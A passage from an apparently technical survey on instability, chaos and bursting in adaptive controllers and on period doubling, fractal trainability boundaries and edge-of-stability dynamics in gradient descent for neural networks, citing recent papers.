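A chaotic gain can still stabilise the plant. Each step multiplies the output by r(t), so the output's long-run growth rate is the average of ln|r(t)|. In runs of more than 10,000 steps from many starting states, Mareels found an average of ½ ln(2b), which is negative when b is below ½. The output then shrinks by an average factor of √(2b) per step, the same rate as for a negative b of equal size. This stability is weaker than what a linear controller provides, because the output can grow on individual steps, the input can occasionally be enormous, and no single bound on the decay covers all starting states.

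The evidence for positive b is partly numerical. Mareels computed cycles of periods up to 55 and found all of them unstable. The computed stable and unstable curves of the period-four cycle cross, which implies chaotic motion by a theorem. The claim that almost all trajectories stay chaotic forever, with the same long-run average, depends on two unproved conjectures.

If a were known, the fixed gain K = a would stabilise the plant whenever |b| is below 1. The adaptive controller, which has to learn a, tolerates an unmodelled term only half as large, but it works for any a. When a is unknown, a fixed gain K works only if |a − K| is below 1 − b. If b can be anything up to ½, one fixed gain therefore covers a range of a no wider than 1.

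The speed of learning also matters. A more standard estimator limits each update by adding a constant c to the denominator, correcting â by y(t) times the prediction error, divided by c + y(t)². Near y = 0 the updates are small, the loop is approximately linear, and the linear stability test allows any |b| below 1. When the output is large compared with √c, the constant has little effect and the limit of ½ applies again. With a = 0, b = −0.6, c = 0.001 and a starting output of 10, Mareels's simulation diverged even though the equilibrium is stable.

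Adaptive controllers can also fail intermittently after long periods of good performance, a problem called bursting. *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems* (España and Praly, 1993) analyses bursting in a plant with one state variable, an adaptive gain and a small constant disturbance. While the output is nearly constant, the measurements contain little information about the correct gain, and the disturbance makes the estimate drift slowly. Eventually the gain leaves the stabilising range and the output grows rapidly. Once the output is large enough to dominate the disturbance, the estimator can correct the gain, and the output shrinks again. The drift can then resume and lead to another burst. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) constructs a bursting scenario for a wide class of estimators without enough excitation.

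The classical remedy is persistent excitation, keeping the signals varied enough to identify every parameter. Let φ(t) be the vector of measured signals that multiply the unknown parameters. Excitation is persistent if there are a window length T and a constant μ > 0 such that, over every window of length T, all eigenvalues of the sum of φφᵀ are at least μ. This sum resembles the Gramian, but it measures how well the data distinguish the parameters instead of how well the input moves the state. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such excitation helps the parameter estimates converge under the assumptions of the particular adaptive law.

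An engineer can provide excitation by adding a varying signal to the reference, but this disturbs a plant that the controller is supposed to hold steady. The signal must also be strong enough, because España and Praly show that bursting can persist when the excitation is weak compared with the disturbance. Mareels cites examples in which unmodelled dynamics destabilise the loop even with persistent excitation.

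### How control engineers respond

Large or uncertain systems may still be controllable despite these failures. For a large network, the most direct remedy is to drive more nodes. If that is impossible, the operator can choose an easier goal. Motter (2015), in *Networkcontrology*, recommends steering a nonlinear network into the basin of a desirable attractor, after which the network will settle to that attractor without further control. The method simulates the future trajectory, finds the point where it comes closest to the attractor, and adjusts the starting state in small steps to bring that point closer. For sparse networks, the amount of computation grows as about n^2.5, so the method can handle large ones.

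Robust control uses one fixed controller that stabilises every plant within some distance of the expected one. Because it does not learn the plant's parameters, it avoids parameter drift, but it can tolerate only a limited range of plants.

A slowly adapting controller still learns, but it changes its gain much more slowly than the plant moves. The plant has time to respond to each gain almost as if it were fixed, so engineers can analyse the motion of the plant and the adaptation of the gain separately. However, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe an instability of the slow adaptation itself, in which small unmodelled time constants in the plant cause the parameters to drift gradually.

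Other modifications limit the estimates directly by ignoring small errors, pulling the estimates back toward a default value, or restricting them to a known set. However, signals can stay bounded without settling. In *Bifurcations and chaos in a periodically forced prototype adaptive control system*, Kuznetsov and Piccardi (1994) studied a controller that pulls its estimates back toward a default value. Its trajectories all stay bounded under bounded disturbances, but they found that a periodic input could still make it chaotic.

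Recent guarantees are much stronger. *Adaptive Control with Set-Point Tracking and Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior* (Shahab, 2025) proves that an adaptive controller for a linear plant can behave almost like a fixed linear one. The effects of the starting state and of each past disturbance decay exponentially. The remainder is bounded by a multiple of the set-point's size plus √μ, where μ is the constant in the estimator's denominator. If the disturbance is constant, the output converges to the set-point exactly. The proof doesn't require persistent excitation, but it does require an upper limit on the plant's order and a known bounded, convex set that contains the true parameters. Every plant in that set must also be controllable and able to hold a constant output in response to a constant input.

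Mareels's example violates these assumptions because the plant has a higher order than the model. Shahab and Miller (2019) address this kind of mismatch in *A Convolution Bound Implies Tolerance to Time-variations and Unmodelled Dynamics*. They show that a system with a bound in which the effects of past disturbances fade exponentially also tolerates some unmodelled dynamics and parameter changes over time.

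*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) extends the guarantees to nonlinear plants, including plants modelled by neural networks. The controller repeatedly fits the model to all past data by least squares and computes the input from the best fit. Li proves that the average squared tracking error falls to the variance of the noise, the lowest level any controller can achieve in the long run. This result also needs no excitation, and the system remains stable under small unmodelled dynamics. The true parameters must lie in a known bounded set, the model must be invertible so that the controller can compute the required input, and the difference between any two candidate models' predictions must grow at most linearly with the signals.

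The controller can be unstable even when its model fits past data well. In one of Li's examples, which has no noise and no limit on the parameter estimate, the output doubles at every step although each estimate fits all the past data perfectly. Each fitted model is wrong only near zero and near the current output, where none of the earlier outputs lie. Restricting the estimates to a bounded set rules this out.

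The number of parameters strongly affects how quickly the controller learns. For d parameters and bounded signals, Li's bound on the average excess prediction error falls roughly as T^(−2/(d+2)) after T steps. Halving the bound takes about four times as many steps with two parameters, but about 2,000 times as many with 20. Li gives examples showing that the rates for this controller cannot be improved in general. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, the guarantee of eventual convergence is therefore of little use for predicting performance in any realistic time. Models with more structure may learn faster.

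Some nonlinear plants are impossible to stabilise with any controller, even if they have only one state variable and one unknown coefficient. Suppose y(t+1) = a·|y(t)|^p + u(t) + w(t), where a is unknown and w is a bounded disturbance. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) uses an earlier theorem to show that robust stabilisation is impossible for this kind of growth if p is 4 or more.

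A rough calculation shows where the 4 comes from. Because of the disturbance, the measurement at time t determines a only to within about 1/|y(t−1)|^p, so the controller cannot cancel a·|y(t)|^p exactly. The remaining error can be as large as (|y(t)|/|y(t−1)|)^p. If every disturbance has the worst possible value, ℓ = ln|y| follows ℓ(t+1) = p(ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)). Solutions of the form zᵗ require z² = p(z − 1), which has real roots only when p is at least 4. Below 4 the roots are complex, so ℓ oscillates and the output eventually becomes small again. At p = 4 the root is z = 2, and the logarithm of the output can double at every step. The controller estimates a more accurately as the output grows, but the output grows too fast for the better estimates to stabilise the system.

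## Large steps: period doubling and chaos in gradient descent

An adaptive controller can become chaotic because learning makes its loop nonlinear. In gradient descent, the nonlinearity comes from the loss, and the iterates can become chaotic even with one parameter. On the double-well loss f(u) = (u² − 1)²/4, gradient descent goes through every stage between convergence and divergence as the step size η grows.

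### From a minimum to a cycle

The slope of the double well is u³ − u, so one step of gradient descent is

u → (1 + η)u − ηu³

The derivative of this map is 1 + η − 3ηu². At the hump, u = 0, it equals 1 + η, so the hump always repels nearby iterates. At either minimum, u = ±1, it equals 1 − 2η, which lies between −1 and 1 only if η is below 1. At larger step sizes, each step that starts near a minimum overshoots it and lands farther away on the other side.

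The iterates don't diverge, because the slope changes with distance. Just above η = 1 they settle into a cycle of two points, p and q, on either side of the minimum. Each point maps to the other:

q = (1 + η)p − ηp³
p = (1 + η)q − ηq³

Adding these equations and dividing by p + q gives p² − pq + q² = 1. Subtracting them and dividing by p − q gives p² + pq + q² = 1 + 2/η. Together they imply pq = 1/η and (p − q)² = 1 − 1/η. The cycle therefore exists only above η = 1, and its width grows from zero as η increases. At η = 1.1, the iterates alternate between about 0.81 and 1.12.

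One full cycle multiplies a small displacement by the product of the map's derivatives at p and q, which simplifies to 9 − 2(1 + η)². This product equals 1 at η = 1 and falls to −1 when (1 + η)² = 5, so at η = √5 − 1, or about 1.236, the 2-cycle loses stability and a cycle of four points replaces it.

### The cascade

An 8-cycle replaces the 4-cycle at about η = 1.288. The first gap between doublings is 0.236 and the second is 0.052, about 4.5 times smaller. The gaps keep shrinking, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite range of step sizes. In a numerical run, Farid found no cycle of period 64 or less from about η = 1.31.

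The standard example of such a cascade is the logistic map, x → μx(1 − x), a model of insect populations that Robert May made famous in 1976. Gradient descent on the cubic loss x³/3 − x²/2 has the update x → (1 + η)x − ηx², which becomes the logistic map with μ = 1 + η when x is measured in units of (1 + η)/η. The period doubles at μ = 3, 3.449, 3.544 and so on, and the doublings end near μ = 3.57.

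In both maps, the ratio of successive gaps tends to Feigenbaum's constant, 4.669. The same number appears for every smooth map whose graph has a single hump with a parabola-like top. The double-well map has this shape for positive u, rising from 0 to a peak and returning to 0 at u = √(1 + 1/η).

We can see why the doublings repeat by recording only every second iterate. Each point of the 2-cycle is then a fixed point, and the twice-applied map has a small hump near the peak. As η increases, this hump goes through the same changes as the original one, so its fixed point also loses stability to a 2-cycle, which is a 4-cycle of the original map. The same argument applies to every fourth iterate, every eighth, and so on. Each repetition involves a smaller region around the peak, so in the limit only the shape of the peak matters, which is why such different maps have the same constant.

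If every gap on the double well were exactly 4.669 times smaller than the one before, the cascade would end at 1 + 0.236/(1 − 1/4.669), or about 1.30. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) computed positive Lyapunov exponents for the same map at step sizes beyond that point. The chaotic range contains windows of step sizes in which a stable cycle returns.

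### Crossing between wells and escaping

At first the chaos stays within one well. An iterate on the positive side crosses to the other well only if it lies beyond √(1 + 1/η), where the map becomes negative. A step that stays on the positive side can reach at most the map's peak value, (2/3)(1 + η)√((1 + η)/(3η)). These two values are equal when (1 + η)² = 27/4, so crossings begin at η = 3√3/2 − 1, or about 1.598.

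A similar condition determines whether iterates escape to infinity. The points ±√(1 + 2/η) map to each other, and every start farther from zero diverges. At η = 0.5 this limit is about 2.24, which is why a start at 2.3 diverged while a start at 2 converged. For η up to 2, the map's peak is no higher than this limit, so iterates that start inside stay inside. For η above 2, iterates from almost every start eventually escape.

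Chen and colleagues prove a classification of these stages into five phases for a cubic map that describes several models, including two-layer networks with quadratic activations and orthogonal training inputs. Substituting z = η(u² − 1) turns the double-well update into the same cubic map, so the five phases apply to it directly.

| Step size η | Phase | Behaviour on the double well |
|---|---|---|
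| up to 0.828 | monotonic | the loss falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | catapult | the loss can rise on some steps, but the iterates converge |
| 1 to a* | periodic | the iterates stay bounded without converging to a minimum |
| a* to 2 | chaotic | cycles of every period exist |
| above 2 | divergent | almost every start runs to infinity |

Chen and colleagues prove that the boundary a* exists but only conjecture a formula for it, which gives about 1.453. The cascade ends well below this, at 1.30, but they call the map chaotic only if it has cycles of every period, so they count the irregular motion between 1.30 and 1.45 as part of the periodic phase.

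Their definition of chaos also does not guarantee that a typical run looks chaotic. At η ≈ 1.453, almost every starting point leads to a stable cycle of three points. Cycles of all other periods exist, but they are unstable, so a typical run never settles on them. A positive Lyapunov exponent along a typical trajectory is better evidence of chaos in practice.

### Outliers and ripples

Gradient descent can cycle even on a convex loss, which has only one valley. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear classifier trained on the average logistic loss. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, this loss has a finite minimum. Let L be the largest curvature anywhere and λ the largest curvature at the minimum. The descent lemma guarantees convergence for step sizes η below 2/L, while the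 linear stability test permits η below 2/λ.

The gap between these limits can be wide. With 99 copies of one example and one copy of its opposite, all labelled positive, L is ¼ and λ is 0.0099. The guarantee ends at η = 8, but the minimum stays linearly stable up to about η = 202.

On two real datasets, Meng and colleagues found that period doubling began at η = 2/λ and led to chaos. They prove that with one parameter, gradient descent converges from every starting point if η is at most 1/λ. For any γ between 1 and 2, however, they can construct a dataset on which gradient descent with η = γ/λ converges to a stable cycle from some starting points. With two or more parameters, such datasets exist for any γ between 0 and 2. The minimum is also stable in these cases because η is below 2/λ, so the cycle and the minimum each have their own basin of attraction.

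The constructed datasets contain a few extreme outliers. In one example, all the labels are positive, with 250 inputs at 1 and 200 at −1, and gradient descent with η = 1.5/λ converges. Adding 15 inputs at 70 produces a cycle of seven steps from the same start. Near the minimum, the classifier gives the outliers' correct label a probability close to 1, so they barely affect the gradient or the curvature. But if a step overshoots to a negative weight, the classifier misclassifies all of them, and their large gradient moves the weight far back to the positive side. The weight then approaches the minimum in several small steps and overshoots again.

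A step of at most 1/λ cannot cause this kind of overshoot with one parameter, but with two, the path can enter an outlier's region sideways without overshooting the minimum in either coordinate. The extra dimension therefore makes convergence less certain, but only for some datasets. On the real datasets, with features scaled to between −1 and 1, Meng and colleagues saw no clear cycle at step sizes below 2/λ in runs from 1,024 starting points per step size.

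Small ripples in the loss cause a different kind of irregular motion. In *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, Kong and Tao (2020) add fine ripples such as ε sin(x/ε) to a smooth loss f₀. The ripples are ε high, but their slope reaches 1 and their curvature reaches 1/ε, so the usual guarantee requires a step size of order ε. A larger step jumps over many ripples. The slope where it lands has almost no relation to the slope where it started, so the ripples act like random kicks even though the algorithm is deterministic.

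For one parameter and a broad class of losses f₀, Kong and Tao prove that every sufficiently small fixed step size gives chaotic motion once the ripples are fine enough. The result depends on fixing the step first and then shrinking the ripples until the step is large compared with them.

Although individual iterates are then unpredictable, their distribution can be predicted. Kong and Tao replace the slope of the ripples with random noise of variance σ². They prove that this random process converges exponentially fast to a single distribution if f₀ is strongly convex. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, the distribution's density is approximately proportional to exp(−2f₀(x)/(ησ²)).

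For f₀ = x²/2 and ripples ε sin(x/ε), σ² is ½, and the density is close to a bell curve with standard deviation √η/2. With η = 0.1, the iterates scatter by about 0.16 around the minimum of f₀. With ε = 0.001, convergence to a point is guaranteed only if η is below about 0.002, and that point could be the bottom of any ripple.

The link from this random process back to gradient descent is less complete. It holds in the limit of infinitely fine ripples and assumes that gradient descent has a long-run distribution that does not concentrate on single points. The evidence that iterates from arbitrary starting points approach this distribution is numerical.

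### Catapults and the exact critical step

With two weights, a temporary rise in the loss can carry gradient descent to a different minimum. Farid works through an example from Lewkowycz and co-authors (2020), with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Its minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where the sharpness is w₁² + w₂². At η = 0.95, only minima with sharpness below 2/η, or about 2.11, are stable.

Farid starts near (1.6, 0.4), beside a part of the valley that is too sharp for this step size. The iterates bounce across the valley, and the loss rises from 0.064 to 0.66 in two steps. The bouncing also moves them along the valley, and they settle at a minimum with sharpness 2.01. Lewkowycz and co-authors named this the catapult phase. By contrast, both minima are stable throughout the double well's catapult phase, and the loss rises only because some steps overshoot.

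A catapult fails if the step is too large. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, find the exact limit for the loss ½(uᵀv − y)², where u and v are vectors of equal length and y is the number to factorise. They prove that gradient descent converges to a global minimum from almost every start if η is below

min{1/|y|, 8/(s + √(s² − 16y(uᵀv − y)))}, where s = |u|² + |v|²

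and fails to reach any minimum from almost every start if η is above it. The first term is there because no minimum has a sharpness below 2|y|, so all of them are unstable once η exceeds 1/|y|.

The second term is easier to understand in terms of the quantity

Q = s − ηy(uᵀv − y) − 4/η

When η is below 1/|y|, the second condition is equivalent to Q < 0. Substituting the gradient update shows that each step multiplies Q by 1 + η²uᵀv(uᵀv − y). This factor is at least ¾, so Q never changes sign. Every stable minimum has negative Q, so gradient descent cannot reach one from a point with positive Q. If Q starts negative, the iterates stay in a bounded region, and the harder part of the proof is showing that they converge from almost all such starting points.

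At a minimum, uᵀv = y and s is the sharpness, so the second term becomes 4/s, which is twice the linear stability limit. For y = 1, the minimum at (4, ¼) has a sharpness of about 16 and becomes unstable at η ≈ 0.125. For step sizes between this value and about 0.249, gradient descent still converges to a different minimum from almost every starting point nearby.

### Chaos on the boundary of convergence

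The surface Q = 0 separates convergence from failure, and the motion on it is chaotic. In the simplest case, y = 0 and u and v are single weights, so the surface is a circle of radius 2/√η. If we write a point on it as u = (2/√η)cos θ and v = (2/√η)sin θ, the update changes θ to −3θ. An error in the angle therefore triples at every step, as it does on the double well at η = 2.

Liang and Montúfar measure this complexity by topological entropy, the exponential rate at which the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with their length. They prove that the entropy is at least log 3 for every step size below 1/|y|, so the number of distinguishable trajectories of length N grows at least roughly as 3ᴺ. Cycles of every period also exist.

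A run almost never stays on this surface, because nearby iterates move away from it. In the circular case, Q typically grows by a factor of about 2.6 per step near the circle, so a run that starts one part in a million inside the circle leaves the circle's neighbourhood after about 14 steps. By then, an error in the angle has grown by a factor of almost five million. The run still converges, but predicting which minimum it reaches would require knowing the starting point extremely precisely.

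For the general problem, Liang and Montúfar prove that a random start from any small region around a boundary point can reach minima of every sharpness between 2|y| and 2/η. Therefore no simple rule, such as a preference for the flattest minimum or the one with the smallest weights, determines where training ends from such starts. This result applies only near the boundary. The entropy bound holds even for tiny steps, although most ordinary starts then converge smoothly. For example, at η = 0.01 and y = 0, the chaotic set is a circle 20 units from the origin.

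### How regularisation makes the boundary fractal

Engineers often add a penalty (λ/2)(|u|² + |v|²) to keep weights small, where λ is the strength of the penalty, not a curvature. Liang and Montúfar show that the penalty makes the boundary of convergence fractal if it is not too large, although we might expect training to be more predictable because the penalty limits the global minima to a bounded set. Near the boundary, only the choice of minimum is unpredictable without the penalty, but adding it also makes it unpredictable whether the run converges at all.

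They simplify the problem by tracking only uᵀv and |u|² + |v|², whose next values depend only on their current values. In the plane with these two numbers as coordinates, the boundary consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each made up of three more copies. For y = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, they estimate its box-counting dimension at 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a set that fills the plane.

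The boundary's dimension determines how much it helps to measure the starting point more accurately. If the boundary is smooth, a tenfold improvement in accuracy cuts the share of starting points with an uncertain outcome about tenfold. If the dimension is 1.249, that share scales as the error to the power 0.751, so the same improvement cuts it only about 5.6-fold.

Gradient descent stretches a region of weight space and folds it so that it covers itself three times. The boundary lies in this region and maps onto itself, so it also covers itself three times. With the penalty, this folding produces the three copies. It also mixes points along the boundary, so starting points that lead to different minima lie arbitrarily close together.

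Liang and Montúfar find signs of folding in more general models. For networks with polynomial activations and a polynomial loss, they prove that gradient descent covers regions of weight space in a similar layered way, except on a set of zero volume and for finitely many step sizes. They do not prove that a region covers itself or contains a boundary, and the argument for chaos depends on both. When a matrix is factorised instead of a number, their theorems hold only for initialisations in which the columns are mutually orthogonal and evolve independently.

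They also trained a three-layer network with ReLU activations, which set negative signals to zero, on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. At moderate step sizes, the final sharpness stayed close to 2/η and varied smoothly. At larger step sizes, small changes in η moved the final sharpness across almost the whole range below 2/η, as the theorem for factorisation would suggest. With weight decay, a penalty of the same kind, a two-dimensional slice through the possible starting points showed fractal regions where training succeeded, reached poor solutions or diverged.

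### Lyapunov exponents in neural networks

Jiménez-González and colleagues measured chaos during training directly. They trained a network with 50,890 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using all the data at every step so that training was deterministic. They then changed each starting weight by up to 10⁻⁸ and tracked the distance between the original and altered runs. At η = 10, this distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps before levelling off. The average exponent over 50 starts was 0.68, so the distance almost doubled at each step.

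The exponents became positive as η rose from 1 to 10. Training reached 90% test accuracy fastest at about η = 7.5, where nearly every initialisation had a positive exponent. The same pattern appeared on other tasks and architectures, including a network with only 83 parameters. The follow-up *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) uses this transition to chaos as a test case.

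These exponents describe the first few dozen steps, not a chaotic attractor. At η = 7.5, the network goes on to learn the task. The result concerns how quickly training reaches 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a modest target, and does not show that chaos leads to better final accuracy. With sigmoid activations, training was about equally fast over a wide range of step sizes, so chaos and fast learning do not always coincide closely.

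Later in training, the chaos can be much weaker. Farid trained a small transformer at 56 step sizes with three random seeds. At small steps the loss alternated above and below a falling trend, and at larger steps it fluctuated irregularly. But near the end of training, small displacements grew by at most 1.9% over two steps. Farid could not resolve a full doubling cascade. It may not occur, possibly because a network's sharpness can fall in response to the oscillations.

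### Fractal boundaries of trainability

The boundary between successful and failed training can also be fractal when we vary the step size instead of the starting point. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, using a separate learning rate for each of the two layers. Each point in a grid of learning rates represents one training run, coloured by whether it converged. In all six set-ups, zooming in by more than ten powers of ten kept revealing new detail. One set-up had no activation function and another trained on a single example, so a fractal boundary requires neither a nonlinear activation nor complicated data. Even without an activation function, the loss is nonlinear in the weights because the network multiplies the weights of the two layers together.

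Sohl-Dickstein chose the zoomed regions by hand, and other parts of the boundary are smooth. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the output layer trains, so the loss is quadratic and the boundary is a simple threshold.

*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) repeated the experiment on a transformer with 95,973 parameters, trained with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step for each parameter. The boundary's estimated dimension ranged from about 1.54 to 1.98. The highest values are hard to interpret because randomly scattered successes and failures would also give a dimension close to 2. Torkamandi also counts a run as failed if its loss stays bounded but does not fall far enough, so the boundary depends partly on the chosen cut-off.

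A fractal boundary can arise with only one parameter. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on x² + ε cos(2πx/λ), where λ here is the wavelength of the ripples. With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the step sizes at which runs switch between bounded and divergent formed a set of dimension 0.996, close to the maximum of 1 for points on a line. The dimension became positive at about ε/λ² = 1/(2π²), the value above which the loss is no longer convex. When Liu summed this kind of loss over up to 100 parameters, the dimension hardly changed. When the ripples multiplied the quadratic instead of being added to it, the dimension rose slowly with the number of parameters.

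Liu's result does not conflict with the cycles on logistic loss. Liu asks whether the boundary between bounded and divergent runs is fractal, and gradient descent can cycle or become chaotic without coming near such a boundary.

### What smaller steps restore

Most of these theorems assume a fixed step size, whereas many training schedules reduce it over time. On the double well, reducing η to 0.9 at almost any point of the chaotic motion leads to convergence to a minimum. For η between 1 and 2, iterates that start inside the escape limit √(1 + 2/η) stay inside it, and therefore within about 1.73 of the origin. At η = 0.9, almost every start within about 1.79 of the origin converges. If the iterates were crossing between wells before the reduction, the minimum they reach depends on exactly when it happens.

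For regularised factorisation, Liang and Montúfar give a step-size limit that depends on the starting point. Almost every run below this limit converges, and almost every run below half of it converges to the nearest global minimum, so the minimum reached is also predictable.

Outside such solvable cases, proofs about large steps usually cover much less than the experiments. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) study the loss ½(1 − xyzw)², starting with x = z and y = w. They prove convergence to minima with sharpness just below 2/η, but only in a limited region, because the global behaviour looks fractal. One version of their theorem requires η below 1/(8,000,000K²) for a large constant K, although their simulations show the same behaviour at η = 0.2.

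Convergence can also be the worse outcome. On Kong and Tao's rippled losses, gradient descent with a step size below the threshold for chaos converges to a local minimum, but this may lie in a ripple far from the minimum of f₀. With a larger step size, the iterates never settle but spend most of their time near the minimum of f₀. Starting with large steps and then reducing them can therefore find a better point than using small steps throughout.

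## Why neural network training survives at the stability limit

Both minima of the double well have the same curvature, so when the step size η is too large, gradient descent has no flatter minimum to move to. A neural network's loss has minima of many sharpnesses, and the weights can move toward flatter regions during training. Gradient descent can therefore run for thousands of steps at the limit of linear stability, where the sharpness is 2/η, without diverging.

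### Sharpness rises to the limit and stops

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with a fixed step size and measured the sharpness throughout. They computed every gradient on the whole training set, so there was no sampling noise. One network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

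With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose during almost all of training, a pattern called progressive sharpening, but never reached the limit of 600. With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, which is the Hessian eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The swings grew, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

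On a quadratic loss, the swings would have kept growing until the run diverged, but in the network the loss soon started falling again. For the rest of training, the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above, and the loss rose on some steps but fell over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. Jastrzębski and co-authors had conjectured it in 2020 from experiments with noisy gradients.

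The step size determines where the sharpness stops rising. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new limit. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks, a transformer and networks with no activation function.

Staying below the limit is possible but can be very slow. When the gradient flow was computed numerically for VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A constant step size η that respected the limit throughout would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. Training with η = 0.16 took 329 steps. Resetting η at each step to 1 divided by the current sharpness made the loss fall every time, but training was much faster with η fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the loss then often rose.

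Nobody has a general explanation for progressive sharpening. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness falls again late in training, because this loss has little curvature once the network classifies the examples confidently. Some networks never reach the edge. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2025), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, trained networks with large initial weights to a loss below 10⁻⁵ without the sharpness reaching 2/η.

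### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training does not diverge by deriving a negative feedback loop between the oscillation and the sharpness. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives an example with only two variables:

f(x, y) = ½(y + ζx)x² + ε(−x − y)

The first term is a valley whose floor runs along the line x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley gets sharper as y increases. The second term tilts the floor slightly, so that moving toward larger y lowers the loss. The number ε sets the tilt, and ζ makes one wall steeper than the other. One step of gradient descent is

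x → (1 − ηy)x − (3/2)ηζx² + ηε
y → y + ηε − ηx²/2

With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the stability limit is y = 2/0.3, or about 6.67. Below this limit, x stays close to 0 and y rises by about 0.003 per step, which is progressive sharpening. Above it, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηy, which is less than −1. At y = 7 this factor is −1.1, so x changes sign and its magnitude grows by about 10% at every step.

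The growing oscillation then pushes y down, because the term −ηx²/2 is negative on both sides of the valley and outweighs the upward drift once |x| exceeds √(2ε), about 0.14. At |x| = 0.3, y falls by about 0.01 per step. When y drops below 6.67, the oscillation shrinks, and y eventually starts rising again.

The same effect occurs on any smooth loss L. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along the sharpest direction u, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient there is approximately

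∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

where L, S and their gradients are taken at the floor. The second term changes sign with x and produces the bouncing. The third has the same sign on both sides and points toward higher sharpness, so a step against the gradient lowers the sharpness. A quadratic approximation of the loss omits this third term, which is why it wrongly predicts divergence.

This feedback can make the system stable again only because there is a second direction in which to move. In one variable, oscillating around a minimum cannot make that minimum flatter. If we hold y at 7 and set ζ = 0, the loss is quadratic in x, and x grows without limit. With ζ = 1, the nonlinearity keeps x in a two-point cycle, as on the double well, but the curvature at the minimum is still 7 and the oscillation never stops.

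### Three timescales

Let A be the size of the oscillation in x and s = y − 2/η the excess sharpness. If we ignore the alternating sign of x, Berthier's equations for their slower motion are

dA/dt = ηsA
ds/dt = η(ε − A²/2)

where t counts steps. The quantity s²/2 + A²/4 − ε ln A stays constant along this motion, so A and s go round a closed loop. If A is 0.01 when y first passes 6.67, the equations predict that y rises to about 6.87, the oscillation grows to about 0.38, and y then falls to about 6.46 before the loop repeats.

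Berthier separates three timescales. The sign of x flips on a timescale of order 1 step, the feedback loop runs on one of order 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley happens on one of order 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.01, these are 1, 10 and 100 steps, but the actual durations also depend on constants. With η = 0.3, a small loop takes about 148 steps, while the drift raises y by 0.3 in 100 steps. The timescales are therefore not well separated at ε = 0.01, but they become better separated as ε shrinks.

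The loops also change size slowly. Berthier finds that their energy (the conserved quantity above divided by ε) changes at a rate proportional to 2 − 9ζ². The 2 comes from the finite step size, which adds energy as Euler's method does to a simulated pendulum, and the 9ζ² comes from the asymmetry of the walls, which removes energy. With ζ = 1, small loops halve in size about every 220 steps, and the system settles at the limit with x alternating between roughly 0.14 and −0.14. If |ζ| is below about 0.47, the loops grow instead, although in Berthier's simulations they eventually level off. Real networks seem to lose energy in this way while only one eigenvalue is at the limit, but the reason is unknown.

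### The central flow

Following every oscillation is unnecessary if we only want to know where training goes. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average the gradient over the bouncing. The xSu term cancels, and x² becomes its average σ², which gives the central flow:

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Below the limit σ² is zero, and this is ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, they choose the σ² that stops the sharpness from rising further:

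σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|²

Substituting this value removes the component of the gradient that would increase the sharpness, so the central flow descends the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. In Berthier's valley, the formula gives σ² = 2ε, which matches the oscillation of size √(2ε).

The flow stops at the limit in that example because y is the only direction along the valley. In Berthier's next example, the valley floor is a plane and the sharpness increases with distance from one point on it, so the limit is a circle around that point. The central flow reaches the circle and then moves along it while the loss continues to fall. A network has many more directions, so it can make progress for a long time without getting sharper.

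This also explains how the loss can rise on single steps and still fall over long periods. Along the central flow the loss never rises, because the gradient still leads downhill after one component is removed. The loss we measure during training is higher by about σ²/η on average because the weights bounce between the valley walls, and changes in this bouncing cause the short-term rises.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. After that, gradient descent moved steadily away from the gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow. The predicted σ² matched the measured variance of the oscillation. They report accurate predictions for a range of architectures, all trained without sampling noise.

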